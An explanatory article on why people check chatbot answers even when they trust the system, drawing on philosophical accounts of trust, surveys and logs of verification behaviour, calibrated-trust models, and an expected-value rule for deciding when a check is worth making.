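# How people check AI outputs when they do not distrust the system

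## What are trust, reliance and checking, and can they go together?

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to depend on machines that select information, make decisions or control a process for them. These machines include autopilots, factory controllers and, more recently, chatbots. Much of the research is about whether people check a system's output before they act on it. Researchers have long assumed that people check less as they come to trust the system, and that someone who keeps checking must have doubts.

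A user can trust a chatbot and still check its answers. One frequent chatbot user whom Pyae surveyed for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) wrote, "I usually trust chatbot response when I provide all necessary data to it," and then added that they "always check the response".

The user qualifies the trust with "usually" and with the condition about supplying the data, so the check may be meant for times when the condition fails. But the user "always" checks, even when the condition holds. Either the user does not really trust the chatbot at those times, or a person can trust an answer and still check it. People who study trust disagree about which is right because they disagree about what trust is.

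### The terms and how researchers measure them

There is no generally agreed definition of trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a widely accepted one, which defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. The agent can be a person or a machine.

Reliance is the behaviour of using a system or acting on its output. Lee and See connect trust to reliance with a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. For example, someone who asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form may believe it has handled such questions well before, feel they can count on it, intend to follow its answer, and then fill in the form accordingly. The sequence can break at several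 points, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether people rely on a system.

Checking means seeking evidence about whether an output is right before acting on it, as when a user opens the cited source before forwarding a chatbot's answer. Monitoring means watching a running system, or the raw data behind it, for faults, as when a pilot scans the instruments while the autopilot flies.

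A person can both check an AI's answer and rely on it. Someone who looks up whether a chatbot's answer is correct, finds that it is and then uses it has done both. A record of whether people used the answer would not distinguish that person from someone who used it without reading it.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes how researchers measure trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, so a questionnaire is the obvious way to measure it. Pyae asked people to rate one statement, "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", on a five-point scale; other researchers use scales with many items. To measure reliance, experimenters count how often people agree with a system's recommendation or turn the system on. Patton calls this behaviour "dependence" and divides it into "reliance", which is agreeing with an alarm system when it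 stays silent, and "compliance", which is agreeing when the alarm sounds.

Researchers measure reported checking by asking people about it, as Pyae did with the statement "Before I act on chatbot information, I doublecheck it". They measure observed checking by logging what a person does, such as which pages they open or whether they call up extra information before accepting a suggestion. To measure monitoring, they usually use an eye tracker. Patton points out that glancing at a display takes almost no effort, while someone who opens further information must also read it and fit it together with the rest.

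Depending on the study, the same eye movements can count as a measure of trust, reliance or monitoring. Some researchers take frequent looks at the raw data as a sign of low trust, and others take looks at the automated task as a sign of low dependence.

Patton mainly objects to studies that use dependence to measure trust, as though the two always rose and fell together. Such studies can't show whether trust reduces checking. Suppose an experimenter records how often people accept a chatbot's answers without opening a source, and labels this "trust". The high-trust participants will check less by definition. The finding would be the same if no participant had any opinion of the chatbot and some were just in a hurry.

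### Accounts on which trusting means not checking

Several philosophers argue that not checking is part of what trust is. In *Trust and Belief* (2014), Keren argues that trusting someone means declining to take precautions against their letting you down. He gives the example of a shop owner who leaves an employee alone with a full till. If she turns on the security camera to watch him, she does not really trust him, even if she believes he is honest or is quite optimistic that he is.

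Trusting someone takes more than failing to take precautions. An owner who is so nervous about a new employee that she forgets to switch on the camera does not trust him just because she left it off. To trust him, she must see a reason not to switch it on, and that reason must come from something she believes about him. Keren calls this a preemptive reason, a term from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz for a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A command from a legitimate authority similarly gives people a reason to do something and a reason not to act on some of their own views about whether to do it.

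Keren then applies this to believing what somebody says. The main risk there is a false belief, and the main precaution is to weigh other evidence, so trusting a speaker involves seeing a reason not to weigh that evidence. One of Keren's arguments is about what a speaker can fairly complain about. Suppose Sandy says "take my word for it", and we do. She cannot then scold us for not weighing our other evidence, since that would take back her invitation. Evelyn, who only gives us a good piece of evidence, can fairly complain if we ignore the rest.

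Keren also considers two people who must diagnose the same patient. They can each examine the patient, form a tentative view and gain some support from the other by comparing notes. But they cannot knowingly both take the other's word for the diagnosis. If both set their own evidence aside in favour of the other's judgement, nothing about the patient supports either diagnosis. Keren argues that this difference between comparing notes and trusting each other is hard to explain unless trust involves setting evidence aside.

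By this standard the chatbot user falls short of full trust, because looking up an answer means going to other evidence. Keren would not have to call the user confused, though. A person can hold a confident belief and still take every precaution when the stakes are high, and the user may well believe that the chatbot is usually right. Trust also comes in degrees on Keren's account, partly according to which precautions a person sees reason to leave out. Someone who glances at one source and does not redo the whole calculation has gone some of the way. (Keren is writing about trust in people, whose trustworthiness includes goodwill and a readiness to respond to being depended on, so applying the account to software stretches it.)

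In Keren's argument, an act counts as a precaution only if the person does it to guard against a risk. Parents who ring the babysitter to say thank you show no lack of trust, although parents who ring to see if everything is all right make the same call. A shop owner who films the till to make a training video does not distrust her employee either. By the same reasoning, a user who opens a chatbot's source to find the page number for a footnote has taken no precaution, although a log of opened pages would look the same if they had been guarding against an error. A check made from habit is harder to classify, because it has no separate purpose, such as making a training video, yet the person may not be thinking of any risk when they make it.

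Climbers talk about trusting a rope, and people talk about trusting the ground. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2023), Nguyen takes this talk seriously and argues that, in one sense, to trust something is to rely on it while putting its reliability out of mind. To trust in this sense is "to lower the barrier of monitoring, challenging, checking, and questioning". We walk on a pavement while thinking of other things, but in a muddy field full of gopher holes we test each step. We still end up putting our weight on the mud, so we rely on it without trusting it.

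Nguyen describes this kind of trust as a general disposition not to question, so a person can question something for a moment without losing that trust. A user who accepted most of a chatbot's answers and looked up a few could still trust it in this sense, but one who checked every answer could not. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust among others, not as a replacement for them, so a user who always checks could still claim to trust the chatbot in another sense.

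*In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) gives a third account, written with AI in mind. It separates two components of trust that other writers treat as one. Simple trust is willingness to rely on a system without "control", meaning without gathering or processing further information about whether it is reliable. Reflective trust is the belief that the system is trustworthy. Someone who has both has "paradigmatic" trust, which Ferrario and colleagues think is what most people mean by the word. Someone can have paradigmatic trust even if they exercised control in the past. For example, a manager who vetted a consultant thoroughly last year may trust them fully now, provided the manager is not still vetting them for the current job.

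Because the components are separate, each can occur without the others. A tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel may rely on them without checking them and without any settled belief about the stranger, because there is no practical way to find out more. People may likewise leave an answer unchecked because checking is too hard, and in that case researchers can infer little about what they believe from the fact that they didn't check.

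The opposite case is a person who believes the system is trustworthy but still exercises control over it. Ferrario and colleagues call this "deviant reflective trust". Their example is two co-workers from countries that have been at war. Each concludes from experience that the other is trustworthy, but neither can shake off an instinctive suspicion. The example is a poor match for someone who double-checks a chatbot's spreadsheet formula, although that person seems to fit the definition.

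The scheme also fits less well than it appears to, because it has no natural place for ordinary, moderately favourable opinions. It defines a system as trustworthy if it has properties that give a person good reason to rely on it *without* control. Believing that a chatbot is usually right is a weaker belief. A user who thinks "it is usually right, but not so often that I should skip the check" does not hold the belief that reflective trust requires, and so counts as having no trust at all, like someone who thinks the chatbot is useless. Ferrario and colleagues do let the belief vary in confidence, which softens this result. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* accommodates such opinions better by treating trust as a quantity that depends partly on how much a person monitors the system. On that account, anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some degree,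 and a user who always checks trusts it less than one who checks less often.

### Accounts that leave room for checking

Lee and See define trust without mentioning checking. A person can expect a chatbot to help, know that it sometimes fails, and check its output before acting on it. The user in the opening example can therefore consistently trust the chatbot and check its output.

Lee and See expect trust to affect monitoring, possibly through a feedback loop. People may monitor highly trusted automation less often, miss occasional faults as a result, and so go on trusting it. They also write that trust "supplants supervision when direct observation becomes impractical". This condition holds in a complex plant, where nobody can watch everything. But a chatbot user who doubts a date can often look it up in seconds, as Pyae notes. When checking is that easy, people have less need to rely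 on trust instead, and researchers have to test whether trust still reduces checking.

In *Trust and control*, the cognitive scientists Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) accept the other camp's intuition that where there is control there is no trust, but only for what they call a restricted notion of trust. On a broader notion, control can lower or raise trust, depending on the circumstances. They distinguish control meant to prevent mistakes from control meant to prevent damage after a mistake. The security camera is largely the first kind, since the employee may behave better for knowing about it. A chatbot user's check is the second kind, because the answer already exists and the check can only stop an error from spreading.

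This difference weakens one of their arguments for the present case. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that control can raise trust by making the other party more willing or more effective, but privately consulting an encyclopedia does not change the chatbot's answer. A later argument applies better. In *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002) argue that control can produce enough trust to go ahead when trust in the other party alone would not suffice, and that this requires trust in the control or the controller. On this view, the opening user has confidence in the procedure of asking the chatbot and then checking, and is content to act on the answer only when it is combined with the check. They must also trust whatever they check it against, so if they use a second chatbot, the same question of trust arises for that one.

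Judging by the opening example alone, I think a fair amount of this dispute is about words, since all parties could agree that the user expects a good answer and looks it up anyway.

To test whether expecting an AI system to be right changes how much people check it, researchers have to treat trust as an attitude and measure it separately from what people do. Keren's and Nguyen's definitions cannot help answer this question, because under them a person who checks more necessarily trusts less.

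Even a questionnaire does not fully avoid this problem, because respondents may define "trust" differently. Someone who understands the word roughly as Nguyen does will read "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", remember that they look everything up, and choose a low number. Their answers about trust and checking will then match the old assumption because of how they define "trust".

### Three explanations of checking without distrust

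A person who does not distrust a system need not trust it fully. In the everyday sense, distrusting a chatbot's answer means expecting it to be wrong. (Lee and See use "distrust" for a failure of calibration, in which a person trusts a system less than its capabilities warrant.) Trusting the answer fully means being ready to act on it as it stands. Plenty of people are somewhere in between, including anyone who picks the midpoint of a five-point trust scale, and they check because they are unsure. Someone who trusts the answers a good deal but checks as much as a doubter is harder to explain, though even that person may have a sound reason if a mistake would be far worse than the inconvenience of checking.

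The oldest explanation is that people check a system's answers to the extent that they are unsure of the system. On this view, the opening user checks because their trust, however sincere, is incomplete. If this is right, and the stakes and effort stay constant, people should check a smaller share of the answers as their trust rises and a larger share when they have just watched the chatbot fail.

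Pyae prefers to explain checking largely as a habit. On this view, checking is "routine epistemic governance", something like proofreading, which competent writers do without suspecting that the page is full of mistakes. The survey included no measure of habit, so this remains a proposal. A habit is a learned response that a familiar cue sets off with little thought. The cue might be a column of figures, or the moment before pressing "send". The habit may well have begun in distrust, for example after the system invented a reference, and continued after the distrust faded. If this explanation is right, checking should continue after trust has risen, as long as the cue is there, and decline when a new layout or routine removes the cue, even if trust has not changed.

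The remaining possibility is that some people consistently check more than others, whatever the answer and whatever the system. This disposition need not be the opposite of a tendency to trust. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who gave people a questionnaire about their general complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and people with low scores only 18.7 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect if complacent people checked less. If checking is a separate disposition, the people who check most with one system should also check most with another, and people who trust a system equally should still differ in how much they check it.

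## How often do people check AI answers, and which ones do they check?

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It found that 49 per cent use an AI chatbot, 42 per cent use one to search for information and 20 per cent use one to get medical advice. Sixty per cent said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew published no question about whether people check what they read.

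Estimates of how often people check AI answers come instead from smaller surveys and a few sets of logs. These estimates range from 1 per cent to nearly 90 per cent, and much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers asked and what they counted.

### What people say they do

Companies ran several of the surveys that ask about checking in general, and some of them have an interest in the answer. F-Secure, which published *AI chatbots* (2026), sells security software, and Resume Now, which published the *AI Oversight Gap Report*, sells an AI résumé builder. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports a survey by Omni Calculator, a calculator website that presumably has an interest in finding that engineers still check the maths.

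University researchers produced the other figures in the table below. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* summarises a global study with the accountancy firm KPMG. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked people in the German-speaking countries mostly open-ended questions about using ChatGPT.

| Survey | Respondents and date | What they reported |
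|---|---|---|
| Allwork.Space | Over 400 US engineers and engineering students, published February 2026 | Nearly nine in ten verify AI outputs before relying on them |
| Ryser and colleagues | 187 chatbot users, December 2024 to January 2025 | 38% always check, 51% check selectively |
| F-Secure | Over 1,000 chatbot users in the US and UK, April 2026 | 29.9% check regularly, 34.6% only sometimes, 35.5% rarely or never |
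| Resume Now | Over 1,000 employed US adults, published April 2026 | 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it |
| Melbourne Business School | Employees in many countries, published 2025 | 66% have used AI output at work without evaluating it |

The engineers report the most checking. Their work often depends on a number that someone can recalculate, and a wrong number can be expensive. Only 6 per cent of them said they trust AI results without hesitation, but the rest could include engineers who hesitate only slightly and trust the results a good deal, so the figure can't show whether the engineers check because they distrust the AI.

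One small survey suggests that people check much less when they ask a chatbot about their health. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 workers on the online research platform Prolific where they looked for health information and what they did with it. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 12 said they cross-checked the information and 30 said they followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. With so few chatbot users, the true share who cross-check could easily be anywhere from about 11 to 30 per cent, even if these 63 people were typical.

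Not all of the other 51 people acted on unchecked advice. At most 42 people cross-checked the information or followed it, and that assumes nobody did both, so at least 21 did neither. Some of those 21 may have asked out of curiosity, and others may have ignored the answer because they didn't believe it. Distrust can therefore reduce checking as well as increase it, because a doubtful user may ignore the answer instead of looking it up.

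Yun and Bickmore also found that people trusted the different types of source about equally but cross-checked some much more than others, which suggests that something besides trust affects how much people check. But other surveys have found that people rate these sources differently. In a Pew poll that the news site Healthcare Dive reported in 2026, 18 per cent of people who got health information from chatbots rated it very or extremely accurate, while nearly half of those who used major health websites gave those sites the same rating.

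The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, reports how often people in 27 countries and territories say they click through from a chatbot's answer to the original news source. Only 4 per cent said "always" or "often", compared with 19 per cent for search engines and 17 per cent for social media.

However, the 4 per cent figure for opening sources is a share of everyone in the survey, and only 9 per cent of them used chatbots for news. Among those who did, 42 per cent said they always or often click through to the sources, according to the trade publication Press Gazette. The share was 56 per cent in South Korea and 26 per cent in Denmark.

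People make some of these clicks to learn more, not to check the answer. Of the chatbot users who click through, 51 per cent told the Reuters Institute that they wanted more detail. These users were still more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify the news or find out about its source. People also use chatbots to check news sources, and a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is.

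The Institute also found that 44 per cent of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots. They may or may not be mostly the same people as the 42 per cent who click through. To find out, researchers have to compare each person's trust with their checking, as Pyae did.

### What logs record

Pew also collected 68,879 Google searches by 900 people, and 18 per cent of the searches produced an AI summary, according to TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. People clicked a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of their visits to pages with a summary, or roughly 120 clicks in total.

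The 1 per cent figure probably understates how often people check the summaries. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, and some of them may have been checking the summary. If every click on either kind of link was a check, people checked this way in at most about 9 per cent of visits. The real share is likely to be well below that, because people click search results for many other reasons. They clicked one in 15 per cent of visits when there was no summary to check.

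These were also searches, and people make many searches for trivial facts that don't need a second source, such as a swimming pool's opening hours. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tenancy agreement may behave quite differently, but Pew's logs do not cover such cases.

### Why the figures are so far apart

The wording of the question accounts for some of the difference. The 66 per cent in the Melbourne study are employees who *have used* AI output without evaluating it, including anyone who checked ninety-nine answers and let one through. The meaning can easily change when other people quote the figure. Ryser and colleagues cite it as evidence that 66 per cent of employees "rely on LLM outputs without verifying accuracy" (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind chatbots), which sounds habitual. They also cite a survey by the accountancy firm EY as finding that fewer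 than a third of users "regularly verify" AI content, but leave out "regularly" when they cite it again later.

The share of people who check AI answers depends just as much on whether "sometimes" counts as checking. In F-Secure's results, the share of chatbot users who check is 30 per cent without the "sometimes" answers and 65 per cent with them. Among the German-speaking users, it is 38 per cent without them and 89 per cent with them.

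F-Secure's respondents also gave answers that are hard to reconcile. 35.5 per cent said they rarely or never check, but when they chose from a list of risky things they had done, only 30.9 per cent picked relying on an answer without checking it at all. Some of those who rarely or never check may not have relied on the answers they left unchecked. It may also be easier to choose "rarely" on a scale than to admit to something on a list of risks. F-Secure also describes the 35.5 per cent in two ways, once as people who rarely or never check answers and once as people who rarely or never check answers "that sound confident".

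Surveys can also show more checking than logs because surveys count the people who check, while logs count the answers that get checked. Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot 20 questions a week and look up one of the answers. All 100 can truthfully say in a survey that they sometimes check, but a complete log would show checks on only 5 per cent of the answers.

Some people probably do exaggerate how much they check, though. The Reuters Institute warns that respondents may misremember what they clicked and may give answers that make them look good. In F-Secure's survey, 89.5 per cent of users said that checking is fully or mostly their own responsibility, so many may be reluctant to admit that they don't do it. Measuring the exaggeration would require surveying people about a chatbot and logging their use of it, which none of these surveys did.

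Logs have the opposite weakness, because they leave out many real checks, such as a search in another window or a phone call to a pharmacist. When F-Secure asked how people check, 76.8 per cent said they search online and 53.5 per cent said they rely on their own knowledge. Relying on one's own knowledge is a borderline case. A nurse who reads a chatbot's answer about a dose may see at once that it matches her training. On a strict definition she has not checked the answer, since she sought no evidence, but she has still compared it with something other than the chatbot.

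About one in five people told F-Secure that they check answers by asking the same chatbot again. A researcher using chat logs might well count this as a check, but it is a weak one because the chatbot may repeat its mistake.

### What sets off a check

For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, interviewed people in the United States and India who follow the news and use a chatbot at least once a week. The interviewees shared their screens and talked through what they were doing, which let the researchers watch them decide whether to check an answer. CNTI chose them for variety and deliberately gives no percentages, so the interviews are better evidence of why people check than of how often they do.

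None of the interviewees checked systematically. This is some reason to be careful about taking literally the 38 per cent who told Ryser and colleagues that they always check. These respondents may mean that they always look an answer over, or always check the answers that matter.

The interviewees tended to check when an answer conflicted with what they already believed. Many said they check only when they sense that something is wrong. One interviewee in India compared ChatGPT's answers about gold trends with their own thinking. Ryser and colleagues found something similar when they asked people about hallucinations, plausible but false statements by a chatbot. Of those who had come across one, 58 per cent said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, such as an inconsistent answer, and another 5 per cent mentioned intuition or common sense.

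People who check an answer only when it looks wrong will miss errors that fit their beliefs and many errors on subjects they know little about. Some of CNTI's interviewees caught the chatbot using old information. One had received last year's college football schedule, and another noticed that all the linked articles dated from early 2024. According to CNTI, they noticed because they already knew the subject well.

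Someone may trust a chatbot in general and still doubt a particular answer because it looks strange. In a survey that measures only general trust, this person will report high trust and frequent checking. They will seem to check without distrust, even though doubts about particular answers prompted the checks.

People may check an answer because the stakes are high, even when they have no particular doubt about it. CNTI's interviewees put more effort into checking when a mistake would have bigger consequences. When they asked about legal procedures or their rights, they confirmed the answers with official sources such as government or law-firm websites. One American said they rely fully on chatbots only for things they don't care much about.

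People often describe the effect of stakes as a change in their trust. About 11 per cent of participants in Ryser and colleagues' study said they consciously adapt their trust to the situation. One said, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at "more like 70-80%" if the answer has to be correct.

The person who gave the percentages seems to be using "trust" to mean a willingness to act on the answer without looking further. An answer does not become less likely to be right because somebody needs it to be right, although important questions may also be harder, and another participant did mention "important and complex questions" together. Under Lee and See's definition of trust, the person who gave the percentages could have the same expectation of a correct answer in both cases, with only the consequences of an error changing.

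F-Secure disagrees that people check more when the stakes are higher. It argues that the decision to check depends on how confident a response sounds, not on its subject. Its published figures don't establish this, because they compare people by how widely they use chatbots. Of those who use chatbots for many kinds of task, 24.7 per cent check regularly, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who use them only for certain tasks or simple ones.

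This compares different people, whereas CNTI's interviewees described how the same person treats different questions. A cautious person may avoid using a chatbot for important matters, check its answers often, and still check most carefully when they do ask it about something important. F-Secure acknowledges that people who use chatbots for many things may have checked little from the start, and may have felt comfortable using them for more things because they weren't looking closely enough to notice the failures.

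The type of output probably matters too. Ryser and colleagues' participants often used ChatGPT for brainstorming and for improving their writing. One of them has it shorten or rearrange their own text, and said that if they don't like the result, they don't use it or use only parts of it. The writer has little to look up in such a case, because they already know what the text is supposed to say. Someone who asks for ten café names can also judge them by reading them. People have more reason to check facts and numbers than ideas, because a wrong date, dose or statistic can look exactly like a right one.

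CNTI's interviewees often skipped checking an answer because it linked to sources, even though the links are supposed to make checking easy. Most took the presence of sources as proof that the answer was accurate. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites were there, then judged the answer by the sites' reputations. They assumed that the chatbot had reported the pages correctly. One American said that "you can always double check if you want to", and concluded that there was no need to.

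That reasoning would be sound if enough other people opened the links and complained about the mistakes. Pew's 1 per cent figure suggests that few do, at least with search summaries. The interviews alone can't show how much the links reduce checking, because some people may have given the links as their reason for not checking when they wouldn't have checked anyway. Experiments that change such cues while keeping the answer the same are a better test.

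When the interviewees checked answers, their most common method was to compare two chatbots' answers. Others used search engines, social media or people they trusted, and a few followed the links to see if the linked pages matched the text. Some only told the chatbot to use "verified" sources, which doesn't show whether the answer matches those sources.

F-Secure also asked people what keeps them from checking. The most common barrier was having no reliable source to check against, which 37.5 per cent named. Another 34.4 per cent said the answer already looked good enough, and 19.2 per cent said checking takes too long. The people without a reliable source may well have doubted the answers they left unchecked.

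### Checking documents and code

A whole report or working program from a chatbot can go wrong in many more places than a short answer can. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, studied whether users question such work more or less than other output. Its AI Fluency Index covers 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges between the user and Claude. Anthropic's researchers used another copy of Claude to look in each conversation for eleven behaviours that they regard as signs of skilled use, including checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out when Claude lacks context.

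In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than in the others, 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning, and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context.

When Claude produced an artifact, users questioned its reasoning less often, but they took more care in other ways. They were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work over several rounds. The drop in questioning is unexpected because, across the whole sample, conversations with this kind of refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning as those without it.

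Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished. F-Secure's survey gives this some support, as 47.3 per cent of respondents said they don't question a response further if it sounds right. Anthropic also points out that factual precision may matter less for many artifacts. Designing an app's layout, for example, involves fewer facts to check than writing a legal analysis.

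Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, such as by running the code, trying out the app or showing a draft to a colleague. This seems likely to explain a good part of the gap for code, because running a small program is usually the quickest way to find out whether it works, and asking Claude to justify it would take longer and show less. The explanation is weaker for documents, because opening a report doesn't reveal whether its figures are correct. Anthropic's comparison combines code and documents. If separate results showed that users question documents less too, the finished look would become a more likely explanation.

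Chat logs are most likely to miss the checks that confirm an answer, including those by people who expected it to be right. Users who look up one of Claude's figures outside the chat and find a mistake will often come back and say so, but those who find that the figure is right have no reason to mention it and will probably just carry on.

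## When is a check worth making for someone who trusts the system?

Checking a chatbot's answer can be sensible even if the user expects it to be right and it turns out to be, just as it is sensible to insure a house that probably won't burn down. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort the check takes.

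Researchers have modeled how trust in a machine should match its abilities and how trust affects what people do. Most of these models are about when people use a machine, so we have to add assumptions about stakes and effort to predict when they will check its output.

### Models of calibrated trust

The idea of calibrated trust goes back to work by Bonnie Muir in 1987. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, describes it as trust that corresponds exactly to what a system can do and how it performs. A driver with calibrated trust takes over the steering when the car can't handle it and keeps using features that work well.

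Muir expected people to find a machine predictable at first, then dependable, and eventually to have faith in it, much as they come to trust a romantic partner. But when Muir and Neville Moray tested this in 1996, operators who had read a description of what the automation was for had faith in it from early on. Lee and See argue that people base their trust on whatever information they have at the time, and at the start they may know only what a machine is meant to do. Similarly, most new chatbot users have heard what a chatbot can do before they see it get anything wrong, so they may start out checking less than they would if they knew its record.

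Whether someone should check more or less depends on whether they trust the system too much or too little. According to the University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams*, people who trust a machine too much leave it running too long without stepping in, and people who trust it too little spend so much time supervising it that their other work suffers.

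Calibrated trust does not determine how often someone should check a system. Suppose two people each know that their pump controller fails about once a month. One pump keeps a hospital basement dry and the other fills a garden pond. Both people's trust is equally well calibrated, but the one at the hospital should check the pump far more often.

John Lee and Moray also considered operators' confidence in their own skill. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose whether to control parts of it by hand or leave them to three automatic controllers. As they worked, they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A fault in a controller affected trust over several trials.

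People tended to use a controller when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. For example, someone who rates the controller 6 out of 10 will tend to leave it on if they rate their own skill at 4, but take over if they rate their skill at 8. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. The model also worked in another experiment with different faults. Patton later found that people used automation more when their trust was high and their self-confidence low, both in a simulated warehouse and in a task that involved detecting hostile ships.

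These results are about whether people use a system. It is less clear what trust minus self-confidence should predict about whether they check it, because self-confidence can affect checking in two ways. A confident mathematician may do a calculation by hand and never ask the chatbot. If they do ask, they are better able to check the result than someone who can't follow the working. A person who trusts neither the chatbot nor their own skill may have the most reason to check but be least able to.

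A later mathematical version of the theory shows the gap clearly. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) give an example in which an operator must choose between automatic and manual control. An operator who chooses automation loses 500 points if the automation has a fault and gains 500 if a fault spoils manual control instead. An operator who chooses manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second.

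If w is the weight the operator gives to a fault in the automation, and 1 − w the weight they give to a fault in manual control, the expected payoffs are:

- automatic control: −500w + 500(1 − w) = 500 − 1,000w
- manual control: 200w − 200(1 − w) = 400w − 200

The operator should use the automation when w is below 0.5 and take over when it is above 0.5. At 0.5 the two options are equally good. Gao and Lee chose the payoffs only to illustrate the method, but different payoffs would not add a third option. The operator can't check first, by giving up a few points to find out which fault has occurred before choosing.

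Lee studied monitoring separately, in an experiment that recorded which information operators used to run the plant. Operators more often monitored the controllers they didn't trust. This fits the idea that people check because they are unsure, but operators who trust a controller less may also run more of the plant by hand and need the same readings to do so.

Lee and See keep Muir's idea of calibration and add two other ways to judge how well trust fits a system. One is resolution, or how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If one chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent, someone who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution. That person will probably check them about equally, even though the first makes twenty times as many mistakes.

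The other is specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it matches the abilities of a system's separate parts, as when a user trusts a chatbot's grammar but not its page references. It has high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's ability changes from one moment or situation to the next. A user whose trust is specific in both ways can save their checks for the answers most likely to be wrong. A user with only a general impression of the chatbot will tend to check everything, nothing or an arbitrary selection.

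Lee and See mostly describe the results of poor trust as misuse, where people use a system when they shouldn't, and disuse, where they reject it when it would help. But they also mention an experiment by Wickens and colleagues that comes closer to checking. Pilots in the experiment had a display that predicted where other aircraft would go. Knowing that the display was only partly reliable helped them divide their attention appropriately between its predictions and the raw data.

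Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and divided trust into three kinds by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on factors such as the task, the person's workload and mood, and the risks they perceive. Learned trust comes from what the person knew about the particular system beforehand or learned by using it.

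If people check because they lack trust, each kind of trust in Hoff and Bashir's model should produce a different pattern of checking. Low dispositional trust should make someone check many systems, low situational trust should make them check on some occasions, and low learned trust should make them check one particular system. These predictions are extrapolations, since the model is about trust and reliance, not checking.

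Learned trust may matter more than disposition, but the evidence is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) found that trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with features of the automation and 0.16 with features of the person. But in studies that compared groups, both kinds of features had an effect of about half a standard deviation.

Situational trust includes perceived risk, so it combines how likely an error is with how serious it would be, as Ryser and colleagues' participant did when giving percentages. Trust and checking can then seem closely linked when the stakes are the cause of both, so it is clearer to treat likelihood and seriousness separately.

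### A rule for when to check

Suppose a woman who sells things online asks a chatbot whether a courier's cheaper service accepts a certain kind of battery, and the chatbot says it does. If that is wrong, the courier will destroy the parcel and she will lose £500 in all. Looking up the courier's rules would take her six minutes, and she values her time at £30 an hour.

Four quantities matter to her decision:

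- p is the chance that the answer is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check will reveal the error if there is one.
- L is the loss she avoids by finding the error in time.
- c is the cost of the check.

If she acts without checking, she loses L whenever the answer is wrong, so her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c for certain and still loses L when the answer is wrong and the check misses it, so her expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is smaller than the first when

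p × d × L > c.

Say she is 98 per cent confident in the answer, so p is 0.02. Because the courier's rules are badly written, she would spot an error only four times in five, so d is 0.8. With £500 at risk, the expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × £500, or £8. That is more than the £3 the check costs, so she should check even though she doesn't expect to find a mistake.

If the parcel is worth £100, the expected gain from checking is only £1.60, so she should send it without checking. Her trust in the chatbot is the same in both cases. At 98 per cent confidence, checking is worthwhile only if the parcel is worth more than £187.50.

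Trust still matters because it determines p. With £500 at risk, the check costs more than it saves on average when p falls below £3 ÷ (0.8 × £500), or 0.75 per cent. So if she became more than 99.25 per cent confident, she should stop checking.

Under the rule, a 2 per cent chance of losing £500 is equivalent to losing £10 for certain. Many people would pay more than £10 to avoid that risk, as buyers of insurance do, so they should check somewhat more than the rule suggests. Someone who hates reading terms and conditions can also reasonably set c higher than the value of the six minutes, to account for the effort.

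### How stakes and cost can hide the effect of trust

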